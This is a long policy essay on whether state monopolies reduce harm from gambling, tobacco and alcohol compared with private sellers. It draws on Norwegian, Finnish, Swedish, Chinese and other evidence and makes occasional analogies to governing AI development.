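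The main contrary evidence comes from *Changes in Norwegian Gambling Habits and the Influence of the Ban*, a report by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF. SINTEF ran separate population surveys before and after the ban and found no significant change in problem gambling. In follow-up interviews with only 48 gamblers, about half of the slot-machine players had stopped gambling or cut down a lot, while the other half gambled as much as before or more. Problem gambling is rare enough that a population survey can easily miss a real fall, particularly when few people respond. Overall, the evidence that the reform reduced harm is fairly strong, though the exact size of the reduction is uncertain.

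### Was it the monopoly or the machines?

Norway made its changes in stages, so researchers can try to separate their effects. The ban on note acceptors took effect a year before the monopoly, when slot machines were still private. Hansen and Rossow (2010), in *Limited Cash Flow on Slot Machines*, used school surveys of about 20,000 teenagers in each of three years, two before the ban and one after it. Gambling and signs of problem gambling both fell significantly after the ban. Rossow's slides also show lower slot-machine turnover and fewer helpline calls, but no change in problem gambling among adults. So a simple payment rule seems to have helped teenagers without any change of ownership.

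The ban on the machines themselves came next, and gambling fell further. No monopoly could offer the machines during that period, so the fall is evidence about banning one product while other gambling stayed legal.

When Norsk Tipping's terminals arrived, turnover, helpline calls and problem gambling among adults all rose again, but none returned to its old level. The state's machines thus did more harm than having no machines but less than the private ones, as one would expect from fewer terminals with limits on losses. Rossow and Hansen (2016), in *Gambling and gambling policy in Norway*, describe the reform as a reintroduction of "fewer and less aggressive machines" under a state monopoly. This history does not show how much harm private operators would have done with the same terminals in the same numbers.

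The monopoly probably made loss limits work better, because a limit protects a player only if it covers every machine. If a player may lose 1,000 kroner a month with each of five operators, the effective limit is 5,000. Norsk Tipping could enforce one limit because everyone played on its server. A licensing system can also do this, though less simply, because it needs a shared register. Germany has had one since 2021, with a standard monthly deposit limit of €1,000 across its licensed online operators. Caps on what one person may do with AI models would also be hard to enforce if that person could switch between companies.

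The monopoly may also have mattered politically. A hundred private operators had fought the reform in court, and they would presumably have fought a requirement to install machines that earned much less. Rossow and Hansen think media coverage of gambling problems and compensation for those who lost revenue helped the government. But the government won in court and had already imposed the note ban on the private operators, so it might have been able to impose stricter machines on them too.

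### Norway since the reform

Norsk Tipping has held its slot-machine monopoly since 2009, but problem gambling has risen and fallen in that time. The share of adults with moderate-risk or problem gambling rose from 3.2% in 2015 to 4.5% in 2019. The University of Bergen, which ran both surveys, listed possible causes, including more gambling on mobile phones, more advertising and greater use of aggressive games.

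By 2022 the figure had fallen to 2.9%. *Omfang av penge- og dataspillproblemer i Norge 2022* (Pallesen, Mentzoni and colleagues, 2023) found that the share of problem gamblers, the more serious group, had fallen from 1.4% to 0.6%. In the meantime, Norsk Tipping had lowered its loss limits, and the authorities had restricted foreign gambling companies' advertising and payments to them. Vixio's *Norwegian Problem Gamblers Halved, Report Says* quotes a regulator who credited the measures against foreign companies. It is hard to be sure of the fall, since 0.6% of the 7,386 people who answered is only about 44 people, and three-quarters of those invited did not take part. Still, the monopoly existed throughout, so its existence cannot explain either the rise or the fall.

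Norway's gambling regulator, Lotteritilsynet, now worries about Norsk Tipping's own online casino, KongKasino, which opened in 2014. *Ansvarlegheit og kanalisering hos Norsk Tipping og Norsk Rikstoto* (Lotteritilsynet, 2026) reports that the casino's number of players doubled in a few years to 400,000 in 2025. First-time calls to the helpline rose by 44% in 2025, almost entirely because of online casino games. Of the 422 callers whose main problem was these games, most mentioned only foreign sites, 110 mentioned both foreign sites and Norsk Tipping, and 15 mentioned only Norsk Tipping. Average losses per player have fallen, according to Norsk Tipping's data, so the new players may include many who play for small sums.

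An example in the same report shows how much design can matter under a monopoly. Lotteritilsynet told Norsk Tipping that its tools for taking a break or excluding oneself were not good enough. In November 2025 the company made them easier to see, and the number of people excluding themselves from KongKasino rose by 350%. For four months in 2024, a fault had prevented users of Norsk Tipping's iPhone and iPad app from excluding themselves, and Lotteritilsynet fined the company 36 million kroner. Public ownership and a mandate to limit harm did not guarantee that these protections worked, so a separate regulator had to check them.

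### Finland's high spending

Finland has also had a state gambling monopoly, yet its gambling spending per head has been among the highest in Europe. It traditionally allowed very large numbers of slot machines, many of them in public places such as shops. Slot machines were similarly available in Norway before 2007, but they were privately owned. The contrast between the two countries after Norway's reform is therefore mostly between two monopolies, with Finland's making its most addictive product much easier to find.

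In 2017 Finland merged its three state-controlled gambling companies into one, Veikkaus. The government said this would eliminate competition between them and help prevent harm. But in national surveys, the share of Finns who thought the system was suitable for dealing with gambling problems fell from 77.8% in 2015 to 71.9% in 2019, while support for confining slot machines to dedicated gambling venues rose from 37.2% to 52.3%. The surveys measured opinion, not harm, but they suggest that many Finns cared more about where the machines were than about how many state companies ran them. Finland is now moving towards licensing private companies to offer online gambling.

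Gambling can grow substantially even when one operator has exclusive rights. A private company runs Britain's National Lottery under an exclusive licence. When the lottery began, average spending on gambling doubled and the proportion of households that spent excessively rose fourfold, according to research that Engebø and colleagues cite. The square rule would predict a fourfold rise from that doubling. The operator had no rival selling the same product, but it had a new product and a reason to sell a lot of it.

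### What happened when states sold tobacco companies

Most state tobacco monopolies covered production, and some also covered imports and distribution. Governments ran them for revenue, so they are a poor test of disinterested management. They are a better test of Buchanan's claim that a single seller will sell less than competitors would, whatever its intentions.

In 2011, Gilmore, Fooks and McKee reviewed the evidence on privatising state tobacco companies, which still made 40% of the world's cigarettes and which the International Monetary Fund was pressing governments to sell. They concluded that new private owners marketed and distributed cigarettes more effectively and lowered prices. Consumption and the proportion of people who smoked both rose, and people started younger. The new owners also lobbied against tobacco control and sometimes ignored existing rules.

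Much of the evidence comes from the former Soviet Union, where international tobacco companies bought factories in the 1990s. Between 1991 and 2000, cigarette production rose by 96% in the countries that received these investments and by 11% in the others. Consumption across the region rose by 40%, mostly in the countries that received investment.

These figures probably overstate the effect of privatisation. The Soviet economy was already collapsing in 1991, and cigarettes had been so scarce the year before that smokers in several cities rioted. Part of the later increase was presumably a recovery from shortages. Tobacco companies also had good reason to invest in countries where they expected sales to grow.

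In Russia, the new owners gained customers among women. The number of women who smoked doubled after the Soviet collapse, according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Number of Russian women smokers has doubled since Soviet collapse*. Tobacco advertising, which had not existed in Soviet times, quickly became widespread. Smoking among men had less room to grow because more than half of them already smoked. The Soviet monopoly had therefore done little to protect men, although it had made little effort to recruit women.

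In Uzbekistan, privatisation affected taxes as well as marketing. British American Tobacco redesigned the country's tobacco tax system, got the excise tax on cigarettes cut by about half, and secured a tax structure that favoured its own brands over competitors' brands. Room and Stockwell fear this kind of influence from private alcohol sellers. The textbook argument that competition with a suitable tax does better than monopoly depends on the government being able to set the tax freely, but in Uzbekistan the company helped to set it.

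A government can still raise tobacco taxes when private companies run the market. Ukraine raised them sharply between 2007 and 2010. Cigarette consumption fell by 13% in 2009 and by another 15% in 2010, while tax revenue rose. A deep recession in 2009 must have contributed to the fall, but the episode suggests that the growth in smoking after privatisation could be reversed.

### Opening Asian markets

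In the late 1980s and early 1990s, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Thailand opened their markets to foreign cigarettes under pressure from the United States, without first privatizing their own tobacco companies. Their experience helps to separate the effects of competition from those of ownership. Economists estimated that cigarette consumption per person in the four markets was nearly 10% higher in 1991 than it would have been if the markets had stayed closed.

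The estimate depends on a statistical projection of what smokers would otherwise have done, and it covers only a few years. Still, it points in the same direction as the Soviet evidence, and it does not depend on a change of owner, because the state companies survived but now faced competitors. This suggests that exclusivity held down sales, even though the monopolies' main purpose was to raise money.

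A government could in principle have offset a 10% rise in cigarette purchases with a higher tax. The long-run estimate for Ukraine implies that a 1% rise in price reduces purchases by about 0.28%, so prices would have to rise by about 40% to cancel the increase. That is much more than the 14% that would have cancelled the increase in spirits purchases in Washington, because smokers respond less to prices than spirits buyers do. Tobacco taxes have sometimes risen by that much, but usually over several years and against opposition.

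In 1990, a panel under the GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization, ruled on Thailand's dispute with the United States. It found that Thailand could not simply keep out foreign cigarettes, but could keep its tobacco monopoly and use it to regulate the supply, price and retail availability of all cigarettes, provided it did not treat imports less favourably than domestic products. Thailand could therefore give up its monopoly over production and still have a single public body limit sales. Most governments with tobacco monopolies never tried to use them to limit sales.

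### Did the monopolies restrain smoking or delay tobacco control?

China is the main counterexample to the idea that a tobacco monopoly protects health. The state has controlled the cigarette industry since the 1950s. Yet men's average consumption rose from 1 cigarette a day in 1952 to 4 in 1972, 10 in 1992 and 15 in 1996, according to *Cigarette consumption*, a map from a World Health Organization atlas. About half of Chinese men still smoke. Rising incomes probably explain much of the increase, but the monopoly supplied the cigarettes and did not prevent the increase.

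Competing companies might still have sold even more. Only about 2% of Chinese women smoke, and private companies in Russia found many of their new customers among women. Chinese women may well smoke little for cultural reasons unrelated to the monopoly, but companies competing for sales would have had a stronger reason to try to change that.

Smoking may have stayed lower under some state monopolies because they were bad at selling. The Soviet industry did not advertise at all, and its private successors gained customers partly by distributing cigarettes better. Buchanan's profit-seeking monopolist does not quite fit this explanation, because it would have advertised whenever a campaign paid for itself. An AI development monopoly that was slow because it was bad at its work might delay dangerous models, but nobody would have designed it to distinguish them from useful ones.

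On a less favourable reading, state companies keep sales down for a while but make governments slower to pass laws that would reduce smoking much further. Ethiopia signed the WHO's tobacco control treaty in 2004, but its parliament took 11 years to ratify it. *Tobacco control and prevention efforts in Ethiopia* attributes the delay partly to the government's ownership of the country's only tobacco producer. This is weak evidence because it comes from one country, the article also cites a lack of political commitment, and many governments without a tobacco company have been slow too.

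Both readings can be true, and which matters more depends on the length of the delay. Suppose, for illustration, that a monopoly blocks new controls and sells 90 cigarettes a year for every 100 that competing companies would sell without them. If controls in the competitive market reduce sales by 2% a year from the start, yearly sales there fall below the monopoly's in the sixth year, and cumulative sales do so in the tenth. With a delay as long as Ethiopia's, the monopoly would have caused more smoking overall.

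But the example assumes that a government facing private tobacco companies would pass controls promptly, and Uzbekistan's tax cut is a reason to doubt that. Gilmore and colleagues wanted governments to explore other ways of supplying tobacco instead of transferring the state companies to private owners, but they did not recommend leaving those companies as they were. The research on the former Soviet Union supports the more modest precaution of putting effective tobacco controls in place before selling a monopoly, while the buyers still have little influence over the rules.

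## Did monopolies stop sellers competing through marketing?

Alcohol monopolies with a mandate to limit harm do almost no promotion in their shops. State lotteries often have no legal rival either, but many advertise heavily because advertising can bring in new players as well as take customers from competitors. Some governments have restricted advertising by every seller without creating a monopoly. The best-known example is the US ban on broadcast cigarette advertising. Tobacco companies spent less on advertising for a few years afterward, but people did not smoke less.

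### The advertising race

Suppose two companies sell similar cigarettes, and each has to decide whether to run an advertising campaign. The table shows their profits.

| | B does not advertise | B advertises |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not advertise** | A earns 50, B earns 50 | A earns 20, B earns 60 |
| **A advertises** | A earns 60, B earns 20 | A earns 30, B earns 30 |

Suppose two sellers, A and B, face the same choice about whether to advertise. A campaign raises A's earnings from 50 to 60 if B does not advertise, and from 20 to 30 if B does. Each seller therefore does better by advertising, whatever the other does. Both end up with 30, though they would have had 50 each if neither had advertised. They could promise each other to stop, but either would gain 10 by breaking the promise, and competition law would usually forbid the agreement. People often describe AI companies' rush to release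 models in the same way, although what those companies spend also produces better models.

These numbers fit business-stealing promotion, in which advertising only moves smokers from one brand to the other. Each campaign costs 20, and the two companies always take in 100 between them before paying for advertising, so one campaign leaves them with 80 and two leave them with 60. A monopolist that owned both brands would cancel both campaigns and keep the whole 100. But people would smoke as much as before, so the monopoly would save money without reducing harm.

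Market-expanding promotion raises total sales. Suppose a campaign costs 20 and attracts new smokers as well as moving existing ones between brands. A monopolist will run it if the new smokers bring in 25 but not if they bring in only 10, though two competing companies would run it in either case. Most real campaigns have both effects, so a profit-seeking monopolist should cancel those that mainly move customers between brands and keep the more harmful ones that recruit new customers. To stop the recruiting campaigns as well, a government has to forbid them in the monopoly's mandate.

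### Shops that do not promote

The Nordic alcohol monopolies have such a mandate. According to WHO, Sweden's Systembolaget and Norway's Vinmonopolet allow no advertising or sales promotion in their shops or on their websites. The monopolies' shops play no music and keep products away from the checkouts so that people won't pick up another bottle while they queue. Larger Systembolaget shops have a "second thoughts trolley" near the till, often with a sign asking customers whether they really need everything they have chosen.

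Staff may suggest a wine to go with dinner, but they have to give neutral information about brands. The monopolies must also treat all products equally, so a brewer shouldn't be able to buy a better place on the shelf. European trade law requires this equal treatment to protect imported drinks from discrimination, so brand neutrality serves trade as well as health. Brand neutrality removes much of the promotion that producers would otherwise pay shops for to take customers from each other.

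A retail monopoly doesn't control what producers do outside its shops. Norway has banned nearly all alcohol advertising since 1975, under a law that applies to everyone, while Sweden lets producers advertise beer and wine in newspapers and magazines. The lack of alcohol advertising in Norway is therefore mostly due to that law rather than to Vinmonopolet's monopoly.

Nobody seems to have measured how much the shop rules alone reduce drinking. Even the model of Sweden without Systembolaget took its estimates of the effect of promotion from research on advertising bans. The monopolies also influence what people choose to drink without advertising. WHO credits their wide range of drinks with helping to move Nordic drinkers from spirits towards wine and beer.

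### Lotteries with no rival

American state lotteries show that a monopoly may still advertise when its job is to raise money. They generally face no legal competition from private lotteries in their own states. Federal law had long kept lottery advertising off the air, but in 1975 Congress made an exception for state-run lotteries, so states could promote on television a product that private companies were not allowed to sell.

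In Germany, the official purpose was instead to combat addiction and discourage people from squandering money. Most of the country's states gave public operators the sole right to offer lotteries and sports betting. When private betting agents challenged these monopolies, German courts found that the lotteries were running intensive advertising campaigns that stressed the social, cultural and sporting activities their profits paid for. The courts suspected that raising money had become an end in itself, despite the official purpose.

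### Advertising to compete with illegal sites

Gambling monopolies have a better argument for advertising than the need for revenue. People can easily reach foreign websites that ignore national loss limits, and they may do so if they hardly notice the legal alternative. Regulators call the movement of gamblers from illegal sites to legal ones "channelling". On this view, a monopoly's advertising is business-stealing promotion that protects gamblers by drawing them away from sites that ignore the limits.

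But a television advertisement also reaches people who don't gamble. Suppose a player suffers two units of harm on an illegal site and one with the monopoly, and a campaign brings the monopoly 100 new players. If 30 of them came from illegal sites and 70 would not otherwise have gambled, total harm rises from 60 units to 100. The campaign would reduce harm only if more than half of the new players came from illegal sites.

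In its 2010 *Stoß* judgment on the German monopolies, the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted the channelling argument that a legal operator has to be an attractive alternative, which may require a wide range of games and some advertising. But it ruled that a monopoly's advertising must remain "measured and strictly limited to what is necessary" to channel consumers. The advertising may not encourage people's natural inclination to gamble by, for example, trivialising gambling, tempting them with big prizes, or making gambling look good because the money goes to worthy causes. The court also held that funding those causes can be a welcome side effect of a monopoly but cannot justify one.

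Later rulings allow a state to expand legal gambling only if it also had a real problem with crime or addiction that the expansion could relieve. The Finnish *Government proposal to Parliament for legislation on a new gambling system* describes these rulings.

A government that breaks these rules can lose its monopoly. The court left the facts to the German judges, but told them they could reject the betting monopoly if they found all three of these: lottery advertising went beyond channelling, private operators were licensed to offer other games, and the authorities encouraged casino games and slot machines, which are more addictive than sports betting. German courts ruled against the monopoly both before and after the judgment, according to a later Advocate General's opinion for the Court of Justice of the European Union.

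France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, rejected a similar challenge in *Lottery and gambling rights*. It upheld the exclusive rights of La Française des Jeux, partly because they keep gambling in a controlled circuit with limited growth. Private investors have owned most of the company since 2019. The European court had already said that a monopoly could be public or private as long as the state controlled it tightly, so the legal test depends more on how the monopoly behaves than on who owns it.

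### How Finland and Norway applied the argument

"Measured" advertising is hard to define. Finnish law requires Veikkaus's marketing to be moderate, but the government concedes in its proposal that neither the law nor the supervisors have settled what that means. Other limits are clearer. Veikkaus may not advertise slot machines or casino games outside the places where people play them, and online it may promote them only to customers who have logged in or asked for messages. It may not pay influencers or use the imperative to tell people to play.

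Even so, Veikkaus may now advertise more of its products because it needs to compete with foreign sites. Since 2022 it has been able to market betting, which the proposal describes as relatively risky. The government had no research on the likely effect of this change. Veikkaus's marketing spending rose from around €20 million a year to €24.6 million in 2023, with most of the increase going to television and betting.

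The company also promoted itself in less obvious ways. One study cited in the proposal found that its sports posts on social media often looked like news or journalism. Another found that only about 10% of its social media messages mentioned age limits or responsible gambling, a smaller share than for gambling companies in Sweden.

In Norway, unlawful operators had about 12% of the gambling market in 2023, according to the regulator Lotteritilsynet (2024). Norsk Tipping, the state monopoly, reported more online players in the preceding years, especially in games that compete directly with those operators. This is what we would expect if it were successfully drawing gamblers away from them. But Norway had also restricted foreign companies' advertising and payments, so Norsk Tipping's own marketing may have contributed little. Some of its new players may also not have gambled online before.

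### Sweden before and after licensing

Sweden opened online gambling to licensed private companies in January 2019. Advertising spending had nearly doubled in the two years before the reform, and it fell afterwards. If exclusivity had been holding advertising down, spending should have risen after the reform.

| Year | Gambling advertising (billion kronor) |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.8 |
| 2017 | 5.5 |
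| 2018 | 7.3 |
| 2019 | 5.7 |
| 2020 | 3.7 |
| 2021 | 4.0 |
| 2022 | 3.4 |

The first two figures are from IGA Group's *Swedish media got a lot fatter off gambling ad revenue in 2017* (2018). The rest are the Swedish regulator's, as reported in Fletcher's *Traditional gambling advertising spend declines in Sweden* and Vixio's *Gambling Advertising Falls Across Europe* (2023).

The rise in advertising came mostly from companies that had no Swedish permit. Kindred, which owns Unibet, spent 442 million kronor in 2017, and LeoVegas spent 313 million, 83% more than the year before. A researcher interviewed for *Gambling Industry Strategies to Influence the Reform of State Online Monopolies* (Sama and Hiilamo, 2024) estimated that unregulated sites had over half of online gambling. The state company, Svenska Spel, was also among the country's biggest advertisers in 2017, according to Casino News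 Daily's *Gambling Companies among Biggest Advertisers in Sweden, Recent Report Finds* (2018). Despite Sweden's legal monopoly, Svenska Spel still had to compete for attention with companies that the state had failed to keep out.

The later fall in advertising spending was not all due to licensing. Companies expecting the market to open had good reason to spend unusually heavily on winning customers first, so measuring from 2018 overstates the effect of licensing. Spending in 2022 was 53% below its 2018 level but only about 11% below its 2016 level. The figures are gross, which normally means list prices before discounts, and they cover only traditional media, so they miss any move to social media. The new law required advertising to be moderate, but Vixio reports that gambling advertising was also falling in northern European countries without tough new rules.

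By then, many Swedes were tired of gambling advertising. Kroon and Lundmark (2020) found that people who disliked gambling advertising in general were more likely to want a ban on advertisements for online casinos, while their class and their own gambling made no difference. Kroon and Lundmark suspect that the flood of advertisements and politicians' criticism of it helped form these attitudes.

Sweden's licensed market still has far more advertising than Finland's monopoly. Swedish advertising in 2022 was about €28 per inhabitant at list prices, while Veikkaus spent about €4.40 per inhabitant in 2023. Even if Swedish advertisers paid only half the list price, they spent about three times as much per person as Veikkaus. The Finnish figure excludes foreign companies that advertise to Finns.

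Finland's plans for licensing suggest that some of this gap comes from the monopoly. In its proposal, the government accepts that harm prevention would justify keeping the ban on marketing the riskiest games. But it rejects the ban because those are the games private companies would be licensed to offer, and customers who never heard of the licensed sites might stay with illegal ones. Under the monopoly, the state could keep its casino games out of public advertising, though it lost about half of the online market to foreign companies.

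### The American ban on broadcast cigarette advertising

In 1969 Joseph Cullman, the head of Philip Morris, told a Senate committee that the American cigarette companies were willing to jointly stop advertising on television and radio if Congress protected them from antitrust law. Congress instead banned the advertisements from 2 January 1971. The companies' willingness makes sense in the two-firm example, where a ban on advertising by both firms raises each one's profit from 30 to 50.

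Cigarette companies' spending on advertising and promotion fell 30% at first, from $361 million in 1970 to $252 million in 1971, according to the Federal Trade Commission. Roy Gardner's textbook *Games for Business and Economics* puts the rise in their profits at $91 million, close to what they saved. But the ban still allowed them to use magazines, billboards, sponsorship and coupons, and they resumed competing through those. By 1975 they were spending $491 million, about as much as in 1970 after inflation.

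Average consumption rose from 3,985 cigarettes per adult in 1970 to 4,148 in 1973. One possible reason it did not fall is that the television campaigns had mainly moved smokers between brands. Another is that the ban also removed most of the advertising against smoking. Since 1967, regulators had required stations that carried cigarette advertisements to give free airtime to health warnings, and consumption per adult had fallen by about 7% by 1970. Once the cigarette advertisements were gone, stations no longer had to provide the airtime.

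The episode is therefore a poor test of what a complete ban would do. *The effect of tobacco advertising bans on tobacco consumption* (Saffer and Chaloupka, 2000) compared 22 rich countries and found that comprehensive bans reduced smoking, while limited ones had little or no effect. A legislature can pass a comprehensive ban without a state tobacco monopoly.

### Exclusivity and mandate

Having a monopoly has not reliably stopped sellers from marketing. The American lotteries were monopolies and advertised to raise money, and the German lotteries did much the same under a law that was supposed to limit gambling. The Soviet cigarette monopoly did not advertise, but cigarettes were often scarce, so it had little reason to look for more customers.

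Marketing restrictions can work without a monopoly, but competing companies still profit from extra sales and will look for gaps in the rules, as American cigarette makers did within a few years. A monopoly whose managers gain nothing from higher sales has less reason to look for gaps, and its supervisors have only one company to watch. Finnish officials, for instance, could settle many questions about Veikkaus's marketing in regular meetings, without formal proceedings.

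Monopolies promote their products least when they have both exclusive rights and a mandate to limit harm, as the Nordic alcohol shops do. Veikkaus also had both, but it gained permission to advertise betting and spent more on marketing. The most likely reason for the difference is outside competition. Finns can open a foreign betting site in seconds, while Swedes who want cheaper alcohol usually have to travel or wait for a delivery.

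## Did states become dependent on the sales they were meant to restrain?

Some states did. China's cigarette monopoly regulates itself and has blocked a national ban on indoor smoking, and several thousand Finnish organisations drew funding from gambling losses until 2024. The Nordic alcohol monopolies show much less sign of chasing revenue. But governments also give way to private sellers of harmful goods, and the few comparisons suggest only a modest difference between state monopolies and private sellers.

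Dependence can arise in at least four ways. A treasury may come to count on the revenue from sales. Charities and sports bodies may do the same if the law funds them from the proceeds. Suppliers may win over the staff who sell their goods. And a single ministry may both own the seller and write its rules.

A state that regulates a harmful good and also earns from its sale has a conflict of interest. This can lead to capture, in which a public body's decisions favour an industry, its beneficiaries or the body's own revenue. A conflict of interest is easy to identify from who holds which job, but capture is harder to prove because nobody can observe what the same government would have done without the money.

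### What ownership adds to taxation

Every government that taxes cigarettes earns more when people smoke more, whoever makes them. A government that owns the manufacturer also gets a share of the profit, but this can be small compared with the tax revenue.

Japan turned its state tobacco monopoly into a joint-stock company, Japan Tobacco, in 1985 and later sold most of the shares. By law, the government must keep at least a third, and the finance minister must approve any new share issue (Japan Tobacco, 2026). *Smoking cessation* (Murphy and Crossley, 2019) puts the company's tobacco taxes at ¥864 billion in the 2018 fiscal year and the government's dividends at about ¥100 billion. If sales in Japan had fallen by a tenth, the state would have lost about ¥86 billion in tax and at most ¥10 billion in dividends.

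Even so, a sum that is small for a treasury can matter a great deal to one programme. The finance ministry's latest annual dividends from Japan Tobacco were 0.1% of Japan's tax revenue but about 44% of the dividend income expected by a state fund for industrial investment, according to Bloomberg figures in Kommersant's *Bloomberg рассказал о последствиях решения России по активам JTI для Японии* (2026). In November 2026 Japan Tobacco lost control of seven Russian subsidiaries and cut its dividend forecast. Japan's finance minister had to assure the public that the investment programme would continue, according to EconoTimes' *Japan Finance Minister Says JT Dividend Cut Won't Disrupt Industrial Investment* (2026). Government stakes in AI companies could make individual programmes dependent on dividends in the same way.

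A treasury that relies on tobacco tax has reason to oppose some controls on smoking but not others. Suppose a pack costs 10, including 5 in tax, and the government raises the tax by 1. If smokers respond to prices as they did in Ukraine, sales fall by about 2.8%, and revenue for every pack sold before the rise goes from 5 to 5.83. A ban on smoking in restaurants that reduced sales by the same amount would cut revenue to 4.86. A treasury short of money should therefore favour tax rises and dislike smoking bans, while a cigarette company has reason to dislike both. Japan is raising its tobacco taxes in steps until 2029 to pay for defence, according to Bloomberg's *Japan Squeezes Dwindling Ranks of Smokers to Fund Defense Plans* (2026).

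### China's tobacco administration

*How China became addicted to its tobacco monopoly*, an investigation by the health newsroom The Examination, reports that the company making nearly all of China's cigarettes shares leaders, staff and a headquarters with its regulator, the State Tobacco Monopoly Administration. The two are formally separate, but together they license retailers, set cigarette prices and choose the health warnings on the company's packs.

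Ma reports in *China has the world's largest smoking population. Is it harming the economy?* that the Chinese tobacco industry's profit and tax reached a record 1.65 trillion yuan in 2025. That was about 7% of national government revenue and nearly as much as the official defence budget. Some cities rely on tobacco revenue far more. In Kunming, tobacco taxes supplied over half of the city budget in 2024, according to World Trade Scanner's *China Smoking Habit Fuels Government Revenue*.

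Most of this money would not disappear if the state sold the company. Tobacco has to hand over 35% of its after-tax profit, the highest rate for any state industry. But *SOEs to share more after-tax profits with govt* (Wang, 2026) reports that all of the central government's companies together handed over only 375 billion yuan in 2025. Tobacco's total was 1.65 trillion, so more than three-quarters of it must have been tax, which a private company would also owe, or profit that the company kept. The government can also use some of the retained profit. In 2025 the tobacco administration put more than $1 billion into one of China's biggest banks.

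The administration has used its place in government to weaken tobacco control. Its executives joined China's delegation to the talks on the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, and the government adopted 51 of their team's 128 recommendations. Its staff then helped proofread the Chinese text. Translators hired by The Examination found 68 places where "shall" had become "should".

In 2014 the government published a draft national ban on smoking in indoor public places. Every ministry had to agree to it, but the tobacco administration and its parent ministry refused. A tobacco control official told the journalist Christian Shepherd that the company began to fight such policies "at all costs" after its sales fell in 2015 and 2016.

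Revenue alone does not explain why China has not raised its cigarette tax since 2015. WHO research suggested that a 50% rise in cigarette prices would bring the government another 442 billion yuan a year, according to Moore's *State Council reform to tackle role of big tobacco in policy-making*. A government that only wanted money would probably have raised the tax again. The tobacco administration's influence is a likely reason it didn't, although leaders may also be reluctant to raise prices for some 300 million smokers.

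In 2018 China tried to reduce that influence by having a new National Health Commission replace the tobacco administration's parent ministry as chair of the committee responsible for carrying out the WHO treaty. But the tobacco administration kept its seat on the committee. The China chapter of the *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (Global Tobacco Index, 2025), compiled by anti-smoking groups, reports that the administration still obstructs smoke-free laws and controls the warnings on packs. In 2024 the administration gained further powers over e-cigarettes.

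### Is the conflict built into state ownership?

Hogg, Hill and Collin (2016), in *State-ownership of tobacco industry*, compare three views of what a state tobacco company does to health policy.

On the most pessimistic view, the conflict is intrinsic to state ownership. A cabinet has to balance its whole budget, so moving the cigarette company to another ministry does not change how much money the government loses when people quit. The WHO treaty's guidelines describe the interests of the industry and of public health as irreconcilable, and a state cannot protect its policies from an industry that it owns. The usual remedy is to sell the company, but the earlier evidence on privatisation suggests that private owners tend to sell more cigarettes and lobby harder.

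A more hopeful view is that the damage comes from having one body both sell and regulate, which a law can change. In Thailand, the main example, the finance ministry runs the state cigarette company, but a committee chaired by the health ministry makes tobacco policy, and the law bars members from any agency with a potential conflict of interest. Thailand has since raised cigarette taxes and required graphic warnings and plain packaging. The state company's sales halved between 2013 and 2022, according to The Examination's *When governments own tobacco companies, who watches out for your health?* (2025). Some of its customers may have switched to Philip Morris, its main competitor, so smoking may have fallen less. Still, the government adopted measures that hurt its own company. China's 2018 reform is a poor test of this view because it left the tobacco administration on the Chinese committee.

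The most ambitious view is that state ownership is an opportunity. A private company has to seek profit for its shareholders, but a government can give its own company a different mandate, including to shrink. On this view, China's state tobacco company sells so many cigarettes because that is its mandate, and the Nordic alcohol monopolies show that a different mandate is possible. No state tobacco company seems to have seriously tried to shrink. In 2007, Vietnam capped the amount of tobacco leaf grown for domestic use, but it also invested heavily in production and planned to export the surplus.

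Hogg and colleagues prefer a legal separation of roles to privatisation and want governments to explore new mandates. *Behind a smokescreen* (Malan, 2020) objects that the treaty's guidelines are circular. They let a state keep its cigarette company as long as it can still fully implement the treaty, but full implementation requires keeping the industry's interests out of policy. The objection is strong if ownership always gives the industry influence over policy. Thailand's experience suggests that it doesn't have to, though one country is limited evidence.

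The Examination's survey found that 17 countries and Taiwan had stakes in tobacco companies that together make more than half of the world's cigarettes. Thailand was the outlier. Lebanon's state monopoly lobbied successfully to delay advertising restrictions and graphic warnings. In China, Egypt and Laos, the three countries the reporters investigated most closely, cigarette sales rose between 2018 and 2023 while they fell worldwide. But Laos is also an example of private influence, because its insolvent monopoly formed a joint venture with the British company Imperial Brands in 2001, under a deal that capped cigarette taxes and secretly channelled millions of dollars to a relative of one of the country's leaders.

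### Finland's gambling beneficiaries

The 2021 systematic review of gambling regimes also covered conflicts of interest, with ten results. Six came from papers that argued a case without new data. Five of those linked monopolies, especially state-run ones, to stronger conflicts of interest, because the state operates the games, regulates them and takes the proceeds. The sixth argued that a state has much the same interest in revenue from licensed companies. The four empirical results, from a mix of focus groups and financial records, also suggested stronger conflicts under state monopolies.

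This finding is nearly true by definition, because a state that owns the operator has a role that a licensing state lacks. It does not show whether monopoly states made worse decisions.

Finland offers better evidence on that point. Veikkaus's profits went to several thousand organisations, mainly in sport, health and culture. These organisations were the strongest lobby for the monopoly, according to the gambling-law periodical IMGL Magazine (2023).

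*What is special about gambling?* (Marionneau and Hellman, 2020) examines 143 articles in Finland's largest newspaper about state monopolies in gambling, alcohol and rail travel. In the years studied, Finland prepared to open its railways to competition and loosened its alcohol laws, but strengthened its gambling monopoly through the 2017 merger. The beneficiaries of gambling revenue at first criticised the merger because they feared for their income. By March 2015 they supported it, and Marionneau and Hellman suspect that they had received assurances about their funding. A worker at a helpline for gamblers pointed out that the debate was all about competition and that a merger would do little to prevent harm, but nobody took up the point.

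Alko had no such network. Its defenders in the newspaper were mostly its own managers and public health researchers, while grocers, brewers and several politicians wanted looser rules. One newspaper's articles are not enough to establish who changed the government's mind.

The beneficiaries' dependence became a problem when Finland tried to reduce gambling harm. New restrictions, together with the closure of slot machines during the pandemic, were likely to cut annual proceeds by around €300 million, to less than €700 million, according to the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Working group*. Beneficiaries stood to lose about 30% of their funding because of a policy meant to protect gamblers. They had already pressed the government into compensating them for their 2020 losses.

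In 2024 Finland stopped tying the organisations' funding to Veikkaus's proceeds. The proceeds now go into the general budget, and parliament decides separately what to give the organisations. The Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Parties responsible for gambling policy* gives the aim as ending the organisations' dependence on Veikkaus's profits and doing more to prevent harm. The state still earns from gambling, so the treasury now depends on the money, but less than the organisations did, because a loss of €300 million is well under 1% of Finnish government spending.

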